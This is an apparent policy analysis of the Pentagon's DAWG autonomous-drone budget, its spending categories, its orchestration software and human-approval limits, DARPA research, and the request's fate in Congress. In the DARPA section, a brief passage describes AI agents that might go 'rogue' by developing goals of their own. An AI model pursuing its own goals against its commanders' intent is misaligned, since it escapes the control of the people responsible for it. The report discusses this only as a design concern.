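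Metz had given Reed a more direct answer about Drone Dominance, saying that operators were "on the loop" all the time, a phrase that usually refers to operator-supervised weapons. Donovan went further in May, when he no longer ran DAWG. He told Defense One that he would like to move away from first-person-view drones entirely, and that commanders should treat the approval to launch an attack drone as the lethal decision. He also said that someone is always involved and that no system is truly autonomous. He presented this as his own view as head of SOUTHCOM, not as DAWG policy.

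DAWG's results are also secret, as Replicator's were. Marks gave no quantities, prices or delivery dates for DAWG. Trimble's *Debrief*, an Aviation Week article about the $54.6 billion plan, still described the organization as "little known". Drone Dominance, by contrast, publishes its quantities and prices to encourage companies to invest, which also lets anyone check later whether 30,000 drones arrived in five months at $5,000 each.

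## How did the request grow from $226 million to $54.6 billion?

On April 21, 2026, less than seven weeks after Marks described DAWG to the Senate, the Pentagon presented a budget that included $54.6 billion for the group. That is nearly as much as the research requests of the Army ($18.7 billion) and the Navy ($36.2 billion) combined, and it would make DAWG one of the largest items in American defense.

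Most of the increase was new money. But DAWG's budget grew much faster than drone spending as a whole, because the administration put nearly all the new money into DAWG's budget line, which had been very small. That included most of the funding added for stopping enemy drones.

### The arithmetic

DAWG has a single line in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the Pentagon's list of research, development and testing programs.

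| Fiscal year and type of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2026, total | $225.9 million |
| 2027, discretionary request | $1,000 million |
| 2027, mandatory request | $53,599.65 million |
| 2027, total request | $54,599.65 million |

The 2027 total is about 242 times the 2026 figure. The increase is $54.4 billion, or 24,070%, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* reports. *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, gives 24,166% because it starts from $225 million. Mandatory funding makes up 98.2% of the request, so nearly all of it depended on reconciliation.

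The discretionary part alone would be 4.4 times the 2026 figure. It would give DAWG about as much in one year as Hicks expected the first round of Replicator to cost over two years.

The percentage increase is so high partly because DAWG's budget started low. The group had no budget line of its own in fiscal 2025, and its 2026 budget was less than half the $500 million that the Pentagon had requested for Replicator the year before. The 2027 request is still 109 times as large as that Replicator request.

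DAWG's $225.9 million for 2026 came entirely from either the annual appropriations or the 2025 reconciliation law, but news reports on the request don't specify which. Senator Wicker's remark in March about "significant funding" from the 2025 law suggests that it came from that law. But he gave no amount, and he may have meant the $500 million that the law provided for systems like Replicator's.

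If the $225.9 million was discretionary, a continuing resolution could keep DAWG going at roughly that rate as a stopgap, but if it was mandatory, the group had no annual appropriation to extend.

### Why do reports give different figures?

The four figures in circulation for DAWG all describe the same request. The mandatory part is $53.6 billion, which Task & Purpose rounded to "nearly $54 billion". Adding the $1 billion in discretionary funding gives the full request of $54.6 billion, which Breaking Defense rounded to "nearly $55 billion".

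The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) adds to the confusion by labeling the $53.6 billion "Drone Dominance", which is also the name of the separate program that tested small drones at Fort Benning. An attachment assigns the whole sum to DAWG's research line.

Larger figures of $74 billion or $75 billion cover drones and counter-drone technology across the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives $75 billion, and ExecutiveGov's *Trump’s FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* gives "more than $74 billion". Both are consistent with the Department of War's *Overview* (2026), which lists $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $20.6 billion for defenses against them, a total of $74.6 billion.

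That $54.0 billion differs from DAWG's $54.6 billion budget, though the two are easily confused. It includes drones that other offices would buy, but none of the counter-drone work that accounts for $14.4 billion of DAWG's budget. The two sums are close only by coincidence. The table below shows how they are related, assuming that the Pentagon counted DAWG's discretionary $1 billion as spending on autonomous systems.

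| Part of the 2027 request | Amount | In DAWG's line? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous systems, mandatory "Drone Dominance" money | $39.2 billion | Yes |
| Counter-drone, mandatory "Drone Dominance" money | $14.4 billion | Yes |
| DAWG's discretionary request | $1.0 billion | Yes |
| Other autonomous systems | $13.8 billion | No |
| Other counter-drone work | $6.2 billion | No |
| Total | $74.6 billion | |

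Even the officials presenting the budget did not clearly separate the two sums. In Rev's transcript of the April 21 briefing, *Pentagon Budget Briefing*, a reporter asked whether DAWG's money included anything for counter-drone technology. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who oversees resource questions for the Joint Staff, replied that DAWG had put forward about $54 billion for offensive autonomous capabilities, and that there was "also" $20 billion for countering small drones. His answer suggested that all of DAWG's money was for offense, but in the budget documents more than a quarter of it is for defense, a job the Pentagon has given to JIATF-401.

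### How large is it next to the rest of the budget?

DAWG's $54.6 billion is about 3.6% of the $1.5 trillion that the administration requested for national defense, and 3.8% of the Pentagon's own $1.45 trillion part of that request. The figure of about 15% that commentators often quote is the group's share of the $350 billion reconciliation package ($53.6 billion, or 15.3%). The Cipher Brief uses the figure correctly, but applying it to the whole defense request overstates DAWG's share about fourfold.

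The $53.6 billion for DAWG was the largest single program in the reconciliation package. It exceeded the $48.7 billion for critical minerals, the $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure and the $47.0 billion for all munitions programs combined. Bloomberg Government judged that DAWG's increase would be the largest in one year for any defense program or office.

The administration asked Congress to raise the Pentagon's annual discretionary funding by $242.4 billion, to $1.1 trillion. Less than $1 billion of that increase was for DAWG.

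DAWG's request is often compared with the Marine Corps's, which The Cipher Brief puts at $52.8 billion, slightly less than DAWG's. But the reconciliation package also contained about $5.6 billion for the Marine Corps, mostly for operations and maintenance. If the $52.8 billion leaves that out, the Corps's total is more than $58 billion, which exceeds DAWG's. The safest conclusion is that the two requests were about the same size. However, the Marine Corps needs its money every year, while DAWG could spread most of its request over several years.

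### How much of the money is new?

The Pentagon official who told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion was for "all unmanned efforts" also said that the request "consolidates and expands" the department's oversight of them. This could mean that the Pentagon gathered existing drone programs under a new heading, in which case much of DAWG's increase would be a bookkeeping change. It could also mean that the Pentagon left those programs alone and added a large new sum.

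About $20 billion of the drone and counter-drone request lies outside DAWG's line, so the phrase "all unmanned efforts" can't be literally true. At the briefing, Jules Hurst, the acting budget chief, named two of the aircraft in that $20 billion, the Navy's MQ-25 and the collaborative combat aircraft, a drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The reconciliation package also has $50 million for a medium-sized uncrewed ship, which the Navy would buy from its own account.

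Most of DAWG's money appears to be new funding rather than money moved from existing drone programs. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. For fiscal 2027, it requested $13.8 billion and $6.2 billion for the same purposes outside DAWG. If the Pentagon had moved many existing programs into DAWG, spending outside the group should have fallen.

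The comparison is imperfect because the 2026 figures are what the Pentagon requested rather than what it received, and it may have defined the categories differently in each year. The Department of War's *Overview* says Congress provided $3.9 billion for counter-drone work in 2026. That is somewhat more than DefenseScoop's figure for the request, but using the higher number doesn't change the result.

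Another official claim allows for more shifting of funds. Hurst said the budget would triple spending on drones and counter-drone technology. Tripling to $74.6 billion would imply a 2026 baseline of about $25 billion, well above the $16.5 billion in DefenseScoop's figures. Hurst's baseline may include money from the 2025 reconciliation law. If that baseline is right, drone and counter-drone spending outside DAWG would fall from about $24.6 billion to $20 billion, and up to $4.6 billion of the group's increase, less than a tenth, could be money that used to go elsewhere.

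Individual budget lines also show little sign of a transfer. Two Pentagon-wide programs closely related to DAWG's work would shrink in 2027:

| Program | 2026 | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned System Common Development | $1,012 million | $37 million | −$975 million |
| Defense Innovation Unit Fielding | $757 million | $434 million | −$323 million |

The two programs together lose $1.3 billion, so even if all of it went to DAWG, it would account for only 2.4% of the group's increase. A simpler explanation for the decline is that their money from the 2025 reconciliation law ran out. That law supplied $1 billion of the first program's 2026 budget and $487 million of the second's. Excluding that money, the second program's funding would rise from $270 million to $434 million. JIATF-401's research line would also grow, from $6.5 million to $580 million, although DAWG's line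 was due to hold most of the counter-drone money.

These are net figures, so they could hide some transfers. For example, a service might have handed one drone program to DAWG while starting another of similar size. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the $54.6 billion was mainly existing funding under a new name. The request mostly consolidates control over new spending, and even that control would be limited, since Hurst said the services would carry out many of the programs.

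The war with Iran does not explain the increase either. Hurst said the Pentagon drew up the budget before the fighting began and included no operational costs from the conflict.

It is harder to tell how the Pentagon arrived at $53.6 billion. For many of the missiles in the reconciliation package, the Department of War gives a quantity as well as a cost, such as 685 Tomahawks for $1.8 billion, but DAWG's entry has no quantity. The public version gives an amount for each of five broad purposes and refers readers to classified material for more detail, so outsiders cannot check the estimates behind those amounts.

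### One year's money or five?

DAWG could spend most of the $54.6 billion over several years, so the figure is not directly comparable with the $225.9 million budget. It could spread the $53.6 billion in mandatory money over five years, an average of $10.7 billion a year. It could also speed up and use the money in two years, the Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, which would average $26.8 billion a year.

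The five-year average is a better measure of the growth in DAWG's work than the full request. The average is still about 47 times the group's 2026 budget, though only around a fifth of what the Marine Corps requested for one year.

Actual spending would probably exceed $10.7 billion a year at first and fall below that later. The official said DAWG would focus in the first years on buying, operating and maintaining drones, and on training people to use them. It would then scale back to a level that kept factories working without producing more drones than the military needed.

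The Pentagon's handling of the 2025 reconciliation law also suggests that it might not wait five years. It planned to allocate $151.5 billion of the $153.3 billion from that law in fiscal 2026. Contracts lagged well behind that plan.

### Why did the administration use reconciliation?

At the April briefing, a Breaking Defense reporter asked Hurst what risk the Pentagon was taking by putting such high priorities in a bill that might not pass. Hurst said mandatory money allows more flexibility over when to sign contracts. He said it also suits one-time increases and technology that changes quickly, citing DAWG and the Golden Dome missile defense project as examples of the latter.

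The first reason has some merit. Research money from the annual appropriations is normally available for two years, so five years would give DAWG more time to test a drone and reject it. Hurst gave the example of the Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies important to defense. If the office found few good investments in the first year, it could save its $20 billion for later. DAWG could wait for a better drone instead of rushing to buy a mediocre one before its money expired.

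Hegseth has argued most forcefully that the spending won't need to be repeated. He said the Pentagon needed the full amount to change how it works, and called it a one-time generational investment that would affect the military for decades, according to UA.News's summary of an October Breaking Defense report. Hurst had called the whole defense budget a "generational investment" in April.

Some of the request fits that description, such as the money to develop software that lets drones work together. Other parts pay for recurring costs. About $4.3 billion is for "force generation", which includes personnel, exercises and upkeep. The military would still need trained operators after the five years, and the plan to keep factories working assumes it would still be buying drones. If the mandatory money came only once, the annual budget would have to take over those costs. DAWG's request in the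 annual budget for 2027 was $1 billion, less than a tenth of the average yearly spending the mandatory money would support.

Hurst's third reason, fast-changing technology, is an argument for flexible money, which Congress can also provide through annual appropriations. The Pentagon had already sought flexibility another way, by putting DAWG's entire request in a research account. Whitney defended that choice at the briefing, saying that drones now change within weeks, so the Pentagon would not settle on one design and buy it forever. He added that research money can pay for finished equipment, but the Pentagon doesn't typically use it to buy a large lot of any one item.

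That explanation is hard to reconcile with other official descriptions of the plan. The *Mandatory Budget Overview* promises "mass procurement" of small drones. Hurst told a CNN reporter at the same briefing that the roughly $70 billion for drones and counter-drone technology was all going into "existing systems and technologies". Large orders for existing weapons normally belong in a procurement account. The explanation and these descriptions can both be true if DAWG buys many designs in modest numbers and replaces them often, as Donovan wanted to do, but they conflict if it places large orders for a few designs.

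Hurst did not include among his three reasons the advantage that reconciliation needs no Democratic votes. Reconciliation also made the request more vulnerable, because DAWG's increase depended on an extra law that Congress did not have to take up. Breaking Defense called the choice a gamble at the time. It noted that Democrats could win a chamber in the midterm elections, which would make another reconciliation bill unlikely, so 2027 might be a one-year surge.

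Reporters asked Hurst several times what the Pentagon would do if the bill failed. "We wouldn't ask for the money if we didn't want it," he told one. He said officials would go back to the White House and Congress to work out a new strategy, but he did not describe a fallback for DAWG.

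## What would the money buy, and what might DARPA supply?

Less than a third of DAWG's $53.6 billion in mandatory money would buy drones and other uncrewed vehicles. More than half would go to stopping enemy drones and to storing and moving DAWG's own. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* divides the sum into five categories:

| Category | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases and industrial demand signal | $16.85 billion | 31% |
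| Defense against uncrewed systems | $14.40 billion | 27% |
| Contested logistics | $13.53 billion | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.50 billion | 8% |
| Force generation | $4.32 billion | 8% |

The purchases would include air, land, sea-surface and underwater vehicles. The budget documents list no products and give no split between aircraft, boats and ground robots. Marks, DAWG's director, said at a conference in September that this is because all of the group's systems are classified, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026).

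Buying small drones alone would be unlikely to use up that much money. The separate Drone Dominance program is a $1 billion effort to field more than 200,000 of them by 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Taps 5 Winners in Drone Dominance Lethality Challenge*. That is less than $5,000 each. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 after the program's second competition. At $5,000 each, DAWG's purchasing money would pay for 3.4 million. Much of it must therefore be for bigger vehicles or for expanding production, unless the Pentagon wants far more small drones than it has announced.

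Contested logistics means supplying forces while an enemy attacks the supply lines. DAWG would lease storage sites and buy thousands of modular container platforms, then move them by commercial transport instead of military ships and aircraft. This would cost almost as much as the vehicles. Distance is one likely reason, since a short-range drone stored in California would have to be shipped across the Pacific before it could be used in a war over Taiwan.

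The counter-drone money would extend protection to more than 250 sites with fixed defenses, mobile defenses and interceptors. The Army requested $994 million to buy defenses against small drones, according to Breaking Defense's *Here’s how the Army plans to spend nearly $1 billion*, and the counter-drone money is more than 14 times that amount. Marks told the September conference that an adversary can attack a $2 billion ship with a $100,000 drone, which is an argument for cheap interceptors as well as cheap attack drones.

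Force generation covers the people, exercises and upkeep needed to use the drones. David Petraeus, the retired general and former CIA director, and the scholar Isaac Flanagan argue that it matters most. They wrote that keeping one Predator drone patrol in the air continuously took nearly 150 people, so trained staff ran short before aircraft did. Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* (2026) reports their warning that the military will waste much of DAWG's money if it spends before working out how troops will train on, use and maintain the weapons. Marks saw a similar problem at an Army Special Forces exercise in Alabama, where the unit was using six to eight systems, each requiring different skills, and wanted the Pentagon to pick one or two.

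The remaining category, collaborative autonomy, pays for the software that makes drones work together.

These categories do not match the list that a Pentagon official gave Task & Purpose, which included procurement, operations and maintenance, training and sustainment. The force generation money would cover both training and maintenance, and some logistics spending would also keep drones running, so the public figures don't show how much the Pentagon expects to spend on maintenance. DAWG's $1 billion discretionary request has no public breakdown.

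### From attack drones to supply robots

The best-known American drone of the kind DAWG works on is LUCAS, a copy of Iran's Shahed-136 that U.S. forces first used in combat against Iran in early 2026. Its commonly quoted price is about $35,000. The Arizona company SpektreWorks developed it from its own target drone, which has a published range of roughly 500 miles and a payload of about 40 pounds. A drone with that range could reach Taiwan from Okinawa but not from Guam, some 1,700 miles away, which helps explain why Marks told senators that the Pacific needs longer-range designs.

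Some evidence connects DAWG with LUCAS, though it doesn't show that DAWG buys the drones. The Pentagon has hired the American company Shield AI to put its Hivemind software on LUCAS so that one operator can manage a swarm. SamSearch's *DoD Grants Shield AI Contract for LUCAS Drone Autonomous Software Integration* describes the work as part of DAWG's, and a Defense One commentary cites the contract as a sign of the group's interest in software.

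Senator Wicker said DAWG would lead on small uncrewed boats, a class that includes the GARC from Replicator. The Navy's medium uncrewed ships are much larger and more expensive. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes $427 million for three of them and for developing and testing their payloads. One of the three is in the reconciliation package and would cost as much as 1,400 LUCAS drones.

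Public examples of undersea and ground vehicles also come from outside DAWG. BeeX, BlackSea Technologies and Vatn Systems won a Navy and DIU contest for uncrewed systems that neutralize mines near the surface or on the seabed, according to Defense Daily's *DIU And Navy Award Three MCM Modernization Prize Winners*. The Army picked six companies in August 2026 to build prototype robots that carry supplies to the infantry. John (2026) explained in *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* that the robots should also be able to evacuate wounded soldiers and extend radio networks toward the front. DAWG's budget documents give no range, payload or price for any boat, submersible or ground robot it might buy.

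### How many drones does $1 billion buy?

One billion dollars buys about 28,600 LUCAS drones at $35,000 each, or about 386 Tomahawk cruise missiles at the reconciliation package's price of roughly $2.6 million each. But a Tomahawk carries a warhead of about 1,000 pounds and flies much farther. A LUCAS could wreck a radar or a parked aircraft, but a bunker would probably survive many LUCAS strikes.

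The price of the drone also leaves out much of what a unit needs to use it, and may leave out the warhead. The Pentagon has said that the explosive payload and its safety mechanism make up a significant part of the total cost of the smallest attack drones, MeriTalk reported. A unit also needs launchers, storage, transport, control software and trained operators, and it will use up some drones in training.

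DAWG's request gives a rough idea of these extra costs. Excluding defense against enemy drones, it includes $22.35 billion for logistics, software and force generation, and $16.85 billion for purchases, or $1.33 of support for every dollar of hardware. If LUCAS needed support in the same proportion, $1 billion would cover about 12,300 drones and some $570 million for their support.

That estimate could be too low, because a storage site can serve many batches of drones and LUCAS may be simpler to support than a robotic boat. It could also be too high, because some of the purchasing money may go to factory expansion instead of finished drones. Not all the drones would reach their targets. If the enemy shot down four out of five, about 2,500 would get through.

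### How orchestration software works

A remotely piloted drone usually needs at least one person to fly it. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that Ukrainian and Russian teams typically use three to six people for one strike by a first-person-view drone. A military that buys tens of thousands of drones can't staff them all that way. Orchestration software reduces the work by combining reports from different sensors into one map, keeping aircraft out of each other's way, assigning tasks and tracking each drone's location.

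Suppose an operator has two drones in the air and orders the destruction of two enemy radars. The software first estimates how many minutes each drone would need to reach each radar:

| | Radar 1 | Radar 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 5 |
| Drone B | 6 | 12 |

A simple program might start with radar 1 and send the nearest drone, A. Drone B would then have to attack radar 2, which would keep working for 12 minutes. A better program would compare complete plans and send A to radar 2 and B to radar 1, destroying both radars within six minutes. Two drones and two targets allow only two pairings, but ten of each allow more than 3.6 million, so the software must find a good plan without checking every one. It must also account for fuel, warheads, air defenses and the chance that a drone will be lost.

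One computer can make this plan for the whole group, or the drones can hold an auction in which each broadcasts how quickly it could reach a target and the fastest is assigned to it. An auction requires more radio traffic, but the group does not depend on a single planner that an enemy could destroy.

CSIS notes that most of today's drones need a constant link to their operator, and that many crash or drift off course when jamming cuts it. A drone with enough software on board can instead continue with its last orders, circle until the link returns, or go home, but someone has to choose among these responses before launch. If the drones can still communicate with each other, they can also redistribute the tasks of any that are lost. If jamming cuts those links too, two drones may attack the same radar while another survives.

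An operator who loses the link to the drones also cannot call off an attack. The only controls left are the limits set before launch, such as a list of targets, a search area or a time after which the drone must abort.

Even with a good link, a person can make the decision at several points. In the example, the operator could approve each strike just before impact, approve the software's plan once, or give the drones an area and let them find the radars. Approving every strike works for two drones, but for 1,000 it would take one person almost three hours at ten seconds each. Several people could share the approvals, or one could approve a group of identified targets at once, so the Defense One commentary goes too far in calling this kind of oversight a "mathematical impossibility" for swarms. However, a person who approves more targets at once can know less about each one.

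### A $100 million prize

In January 2026 DAWG joined DIU and the Navy in launching the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, a competition for such software with up to $100 million for several winners. DIU (2026) asked for software that could turn a commander's voice, text or touch input into instructions for many kinds of vehicles. Donovan, then DAWG's director, wanted commanders to be able to describe their intended effects, limits, timing and priorities instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

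Companies had 12 days to apply. Those selected would go through increasingly difficult rounds, called sprints, working alongside military operators. A company that failed a round would be eliminated, and no new company could join after the first round. DIU promised that companies that performed well would move straight to further contracts. The entrants included SpaceX and xAI, according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones*.

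The software has to recognize speech amid battlefield noise, and Breaking Defense (2026) identified the further problem of making it smart enough to act on what is said. Even a simple-sounding order, such as "Watch the north road and hit any launcher that appears," requires the software to work out where the road runs, how many drones to send, how long they can stay and what counts as a launcher.

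Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are good at interpreting such sentences but sometimes make things up. DroneDJ (2026) reported that several people familiar with the contest told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate orders and that humans should stay firmly in the loop. Translation can still cause harm if the model misplaces the boundary of a search area. An operator who saw the plan on a map before launch might catch the mistake. Donovan said the human must always understand "what the system is doing and why", but DIU did not specify in its announcement whether a person must approve each strike.

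The results are still unknown. TechRadar described a six-month competition, but it was apparently still running when the Pentagon reported progress on November 19, ten months after the launch. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* says the department will publish the results when the competition ends. Evaluators have been testing live how much the entries reduce the operator's workload and how many kinds of vehicles they can handle. The department's statement, which Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relayed, did not name any winners, give test scores, or state the largest number of vehicles one person had controlled.

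The Pentagon has bought orchestration software from at least one company. In August, NODA AI (2026) announced a $100 million contract for a product that it says works with LUCAS and needs no changes to the vehicles. The sum equals the maximum prize money, but NODA did not mention the competition, so the contract is not evidence that it won. NODA also says that missions continue when communications degrade and that no other current software can do this. It published no test data for either claim.

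### Would one system be better than many?

CSIS argues that buying drones is "the easy part" and that the Pentagon's real weakness is the software connecting them. It says the armed services and their suppliers are each building their own version of this software. The Navy has Project Overmatch, the Air Force has the Advanced Battle Management System, and the Marine Corps has Project Dynamis. The Army is working on Next Generation Command and Control with two separate industry teams. Drone makers add to the confusion by selling control software, such as Anduril's Lattice and AeroVironment's AV_Halo, designed around their own products.

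If an Army drone spotted an enemy launcher and the closest armed drone belonged to the Navy, common software could let the Army drone send its report directly to the Navy drone. With incompatible systems, someone might have to relay the location by radio or retype it, and the launcher could move in the meantime.

Ukraine is CSIS's main counterexample. It uses around 400 types of drones and connects them through software called Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. Its developers added functions as front-line units asked for them, and connected it to older NATO systems only after it worked with modern drones and sensors. The Pentagon, by contrast, has tended to start with a grand plan for connecting everything and to spend much of its effort on older equipment. Its chosen backbone, Maven Smart System, was built to find and track targets,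 and CSIS doubts that the Pentagon can easily adapt it to direct thousands of drones.

CSIS therefore recommends one orchestration system that the government owns, companies build and every service has to use. It considers DAWG the best existing office to deliver the system, because DAWG is new, works across the services and has little old equipment to accommodate. CSIS also wants the Pentagon to treat such software as an autonomous weapon in its own right. If a program chooses a target and sends a drone to hit it, the decision to strike happened in the program, even if the drone only follows instructions.

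The case for compatibility is strong and fits what went wrong with Replicator, but the case for a single system is weaker. Ukraine built Delta during a war on its own territory, while the Pentagon has to connect drones with ships, aircraft and missiles it will keep for decades. A single system would also give an enemy one program to hack, and one faulty update could disrupt every service. Common technical standards could let competing products exchange information without those risks, though they would be harder to enforce.

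CSIS's argument for urgency is inconsistent too. CSIS says nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out an entire mission by itself, but later says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Its evidence better supports the narrower claim that Russia has come closest to full autonomy.

DAWG's own approach could either solve this problem or recreate it. The prize challenge requires software that works with any vehicle, as CSIS recommends. But it allows several winners, and the Pentagon is also paying NODA and Shield AI. Shield AI's Hivemind flies the individual drone while an orchestrator directs the group, so the two can complement each other. Several orchestrators in different units would recreate the problem unless DAWG made them share data.

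### How firm is the link to DARPA?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds risky, long-term research for the Pentagon. The May 2026 Defense One article that relayed Petraeus's warning said two DARPA efforts "may feed ideas" to DAWG. This was the reporter's inference, and the article quoted no official who expected such a transfer and described no plan for one. Both efforts were still asking companies and researchers for ideas, so neither had demonstrated anything.

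Materials for Physical Compute in Untethered Robotics asked for materials and components that would let a robot's body do some of its processing. Most robots send sensor data to a processor on board or in a distant data center and wait for an answer before they move, which takes time and drains the battery. As a simple analogy, a rubber foot that stiffens when it hits hard ground adapts without instructions from a computer. If the idea worked, a ground robot could react faster and keep going without a radio link. But DARPA was asking about basic chemistry and physics, which are a long way from a weapon that DAWG could order.

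Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) is closer to DAWG's software problem. DARPA's *DICE* page describes centralized coordination as small-scale, rigid and fragile. DICE would let AI agents form teams by communicating directly with one another, much as the internet works without one central computer. Each agent would have controls on its reasoning to keep it in its role and faithful to the commander's intent. The group is meant to keep working if some agents fail, fall under enemy control or go "rogue" by developing goals of their own.

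This would address a weakness of the single planner that many orchestration systems use, but a group that organizes itself may also behave in ways nobody specified. DARPA uses the term "controlled emergence" for its goal of getting this flexibility without unintended behavior, but it has not yet shown that this is possible.

DARPA was still choosing researchers for DICE in late summer. Its funding notice, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, set an August 25, 2026 deadline for full proposals. In the final phase, DARPA wants to simulate as many as 100,000 agents, according to The Debrief's *DARPA Wants to Build an Army of 100,000 AI Agents*. The program will use only simulations and will not build or deploy real autonomous systems. Even if it succeeds completely, someone else would have to put its algorithms into drones and test them under real jamming.

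Another DARPA request, not one of the two in the Defense One article, fits DAWG's plans more directly. On May 6, DARPA asked industry for ways to automatically store, launch and recover swarms of Group 1 to 3 drones (Everstine, *DARPA Wants Autonomous UAS Swarms, Storage*). DAWG's logistics money would buy thousands of containers, and a container that could launch its own drones would be an obvious use for such research. This does not establish a plan to share the technology, however. The itemized list for the $350 billion reconciliation package mentions DARPA only once, for $174 million of work on the Golden Dome missile defense project.

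### From prototype to production

DARPA research was reaching the armed services through private companies before DAWG had a large budget. Overland AI grew out of a University of Washington team in RACER, a DARPA program on autonomous off-road driving. The Army later hired Overland AI, Forterra and Scout AI to add self-driving systems to its Infantry Squad Vehicles, according to OODA Loop. The contracts were for prototypes, which soldiers were due to evaluate by May 2026, so the companies would still have to win production orders.

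Many prototypes never get one, partly because of how the Pentagon divides the work. In 2018 it split its technology and purchasing office in two. Congress wanted the new research office, which oversees DARPA, to take risks and have room to fail, while the other office handled acquisition and upkeep. The armed services kept control of most of the money for buying weapons. *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the research office has no legal power to certify that the services' budgets match the Pentagon's technology priorities. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended that lawmakers consider granting that power.

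Timing makes this harder, because a service plans its budget well before the money arrives and has to set aside funds for a new drone before it knows whether the prototype will work. If it waits for the test results, the developer may go a year or more without an order. A new drone also competes for funds with the ships, aircraft and vehicles the service already wants.

Some prototypes should not go into production. The Army wound down its Robotic Combat Vehicle program after concerns about its cost and whether it would survive in battle, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up*. More money would not necessarily have solved either problem. So when few projects move from research to production, sensible testing can be a reason as well as bureaucracy.

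DAWG's request would help most with the gap in timing. Because its research money can also buy finished equipment, DAWG could pay to develop a promising drone, test it with troops and place an initial order without waiting for a service to budget for it. The $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy could pay to adapt software from DICE, if DARPA produces something useful while the money is still available.

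The services would still be involved, since Hurst expects them to carry out many of DAWG's programs, and they would have to cover the continuing costs once DAWG's one-time money ran out. A service that never wanted a particular drone could then leave it out of its annual budget, in which case DAWG's money would only have delayed the end of production by a few years.

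## How has Congress treated the request?

By December 5, 2026, Congress had enacted neither part of DAWG's request. The $53.6 billion in mandatory funding needed a reconciliation bill, and on that day the White House budget director acknowledged that the bill would probably not pass. A House committee approved all $1 billion of the discretionary funding in June, and in November Senate Republicans drafted a bill with an "additional" $3 billion for the group. Even if that money were added to the $1 billion, the draft would give DAWG about 7% of what the administration requested.

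### The party-line bill

Some Republicans who write the spending bills had doubts from the start. In April, Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defense spending, told Air Force officials that he would put their "priority needs either in the base budget or in the supplemental", a separate request to pay for the war with Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). On May 12, House and Senate appropriators told Pentagon leaders that the reconciliation plan posed a "big risk" to top priorities if Congress could not pass another party-line bill. Defense Daily's *Appropriators Offer Skepticism On $350B Defense Reconciliation Plan* lists drone production among the programs they asked about.

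That bill would have been the third of its kind in Trump's second term. Republicans passed the first in 2025 and the second earlier in 2026. CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass* recounts that they used the second to fund immigration enforcement, after Democrats had refused for months to fund the agencies without reforms. That left the Pentagon's $350 billion for the third bill.

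*'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that Senate appropriators were lowering expectations of a third bill. According to McDougall, the title quotes Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee. Mitch McConnell, who chairs its defense subcommittee, said it was "safe to conclude" that there would be no third bill, Defense Daily reported.

Appropriators had an institutional reason to object, because reconciliation shifts their decisions to the armed services committees. Senate appropriators also had votes on the floor, where Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. Even with the vice president breaking ties, four Republican defections would have defeated a party-line bill.

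In a June social media post quoted by MeriTalk, Trump urged Republicans in Congress to "IMMEDIATELY advance and pass" the $350 billion. In July the House adopted a budget resolution, the first step toward a reconciliation bill, by a two-vote margin. It allowed only $60 billion for defense, Mesa (2026) reported in *Trump pushes $350B military bill*. DAWG's mandatory request alone would have used up 89% of that. House leaders intended the $60 billion for urgent needs arising from the war with Iran and the rest of the Pentagon's list for a later bill, according to Holland & Knight's analysis for Legal 500. DAWG was therefore unlikely to get much even if the July plan had succeeded. The Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the midterm elections.

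In October, Hegseth was still asking for the money, telling an Army conference that the Pentagon needed roughly $50 billion through reconciliation to produce autonomous systems in far greater numbers. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, treated this as separate from the $53.6 billion in the budget request. It was almost certainly the same money, since the $53.6 billion was also a reconciliation request and Hegseth described both as a one-time investment.

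Two weeks later, Politico reported that defense officials and congressional staff were working on a smaller budget of about $1.1 trillion (Rainey, 2026, *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request*). That is roughly the size of the discretionary request alone.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers in the November 3 elections, which left Republicans two months to pass the bill. On November 10, Senate Republicans reportedly approved a nonbinding resolution in favor of passing it. Trump repeated his demand two days later and accused Democrats of planning to "BLOCK and RESIST" the spending.

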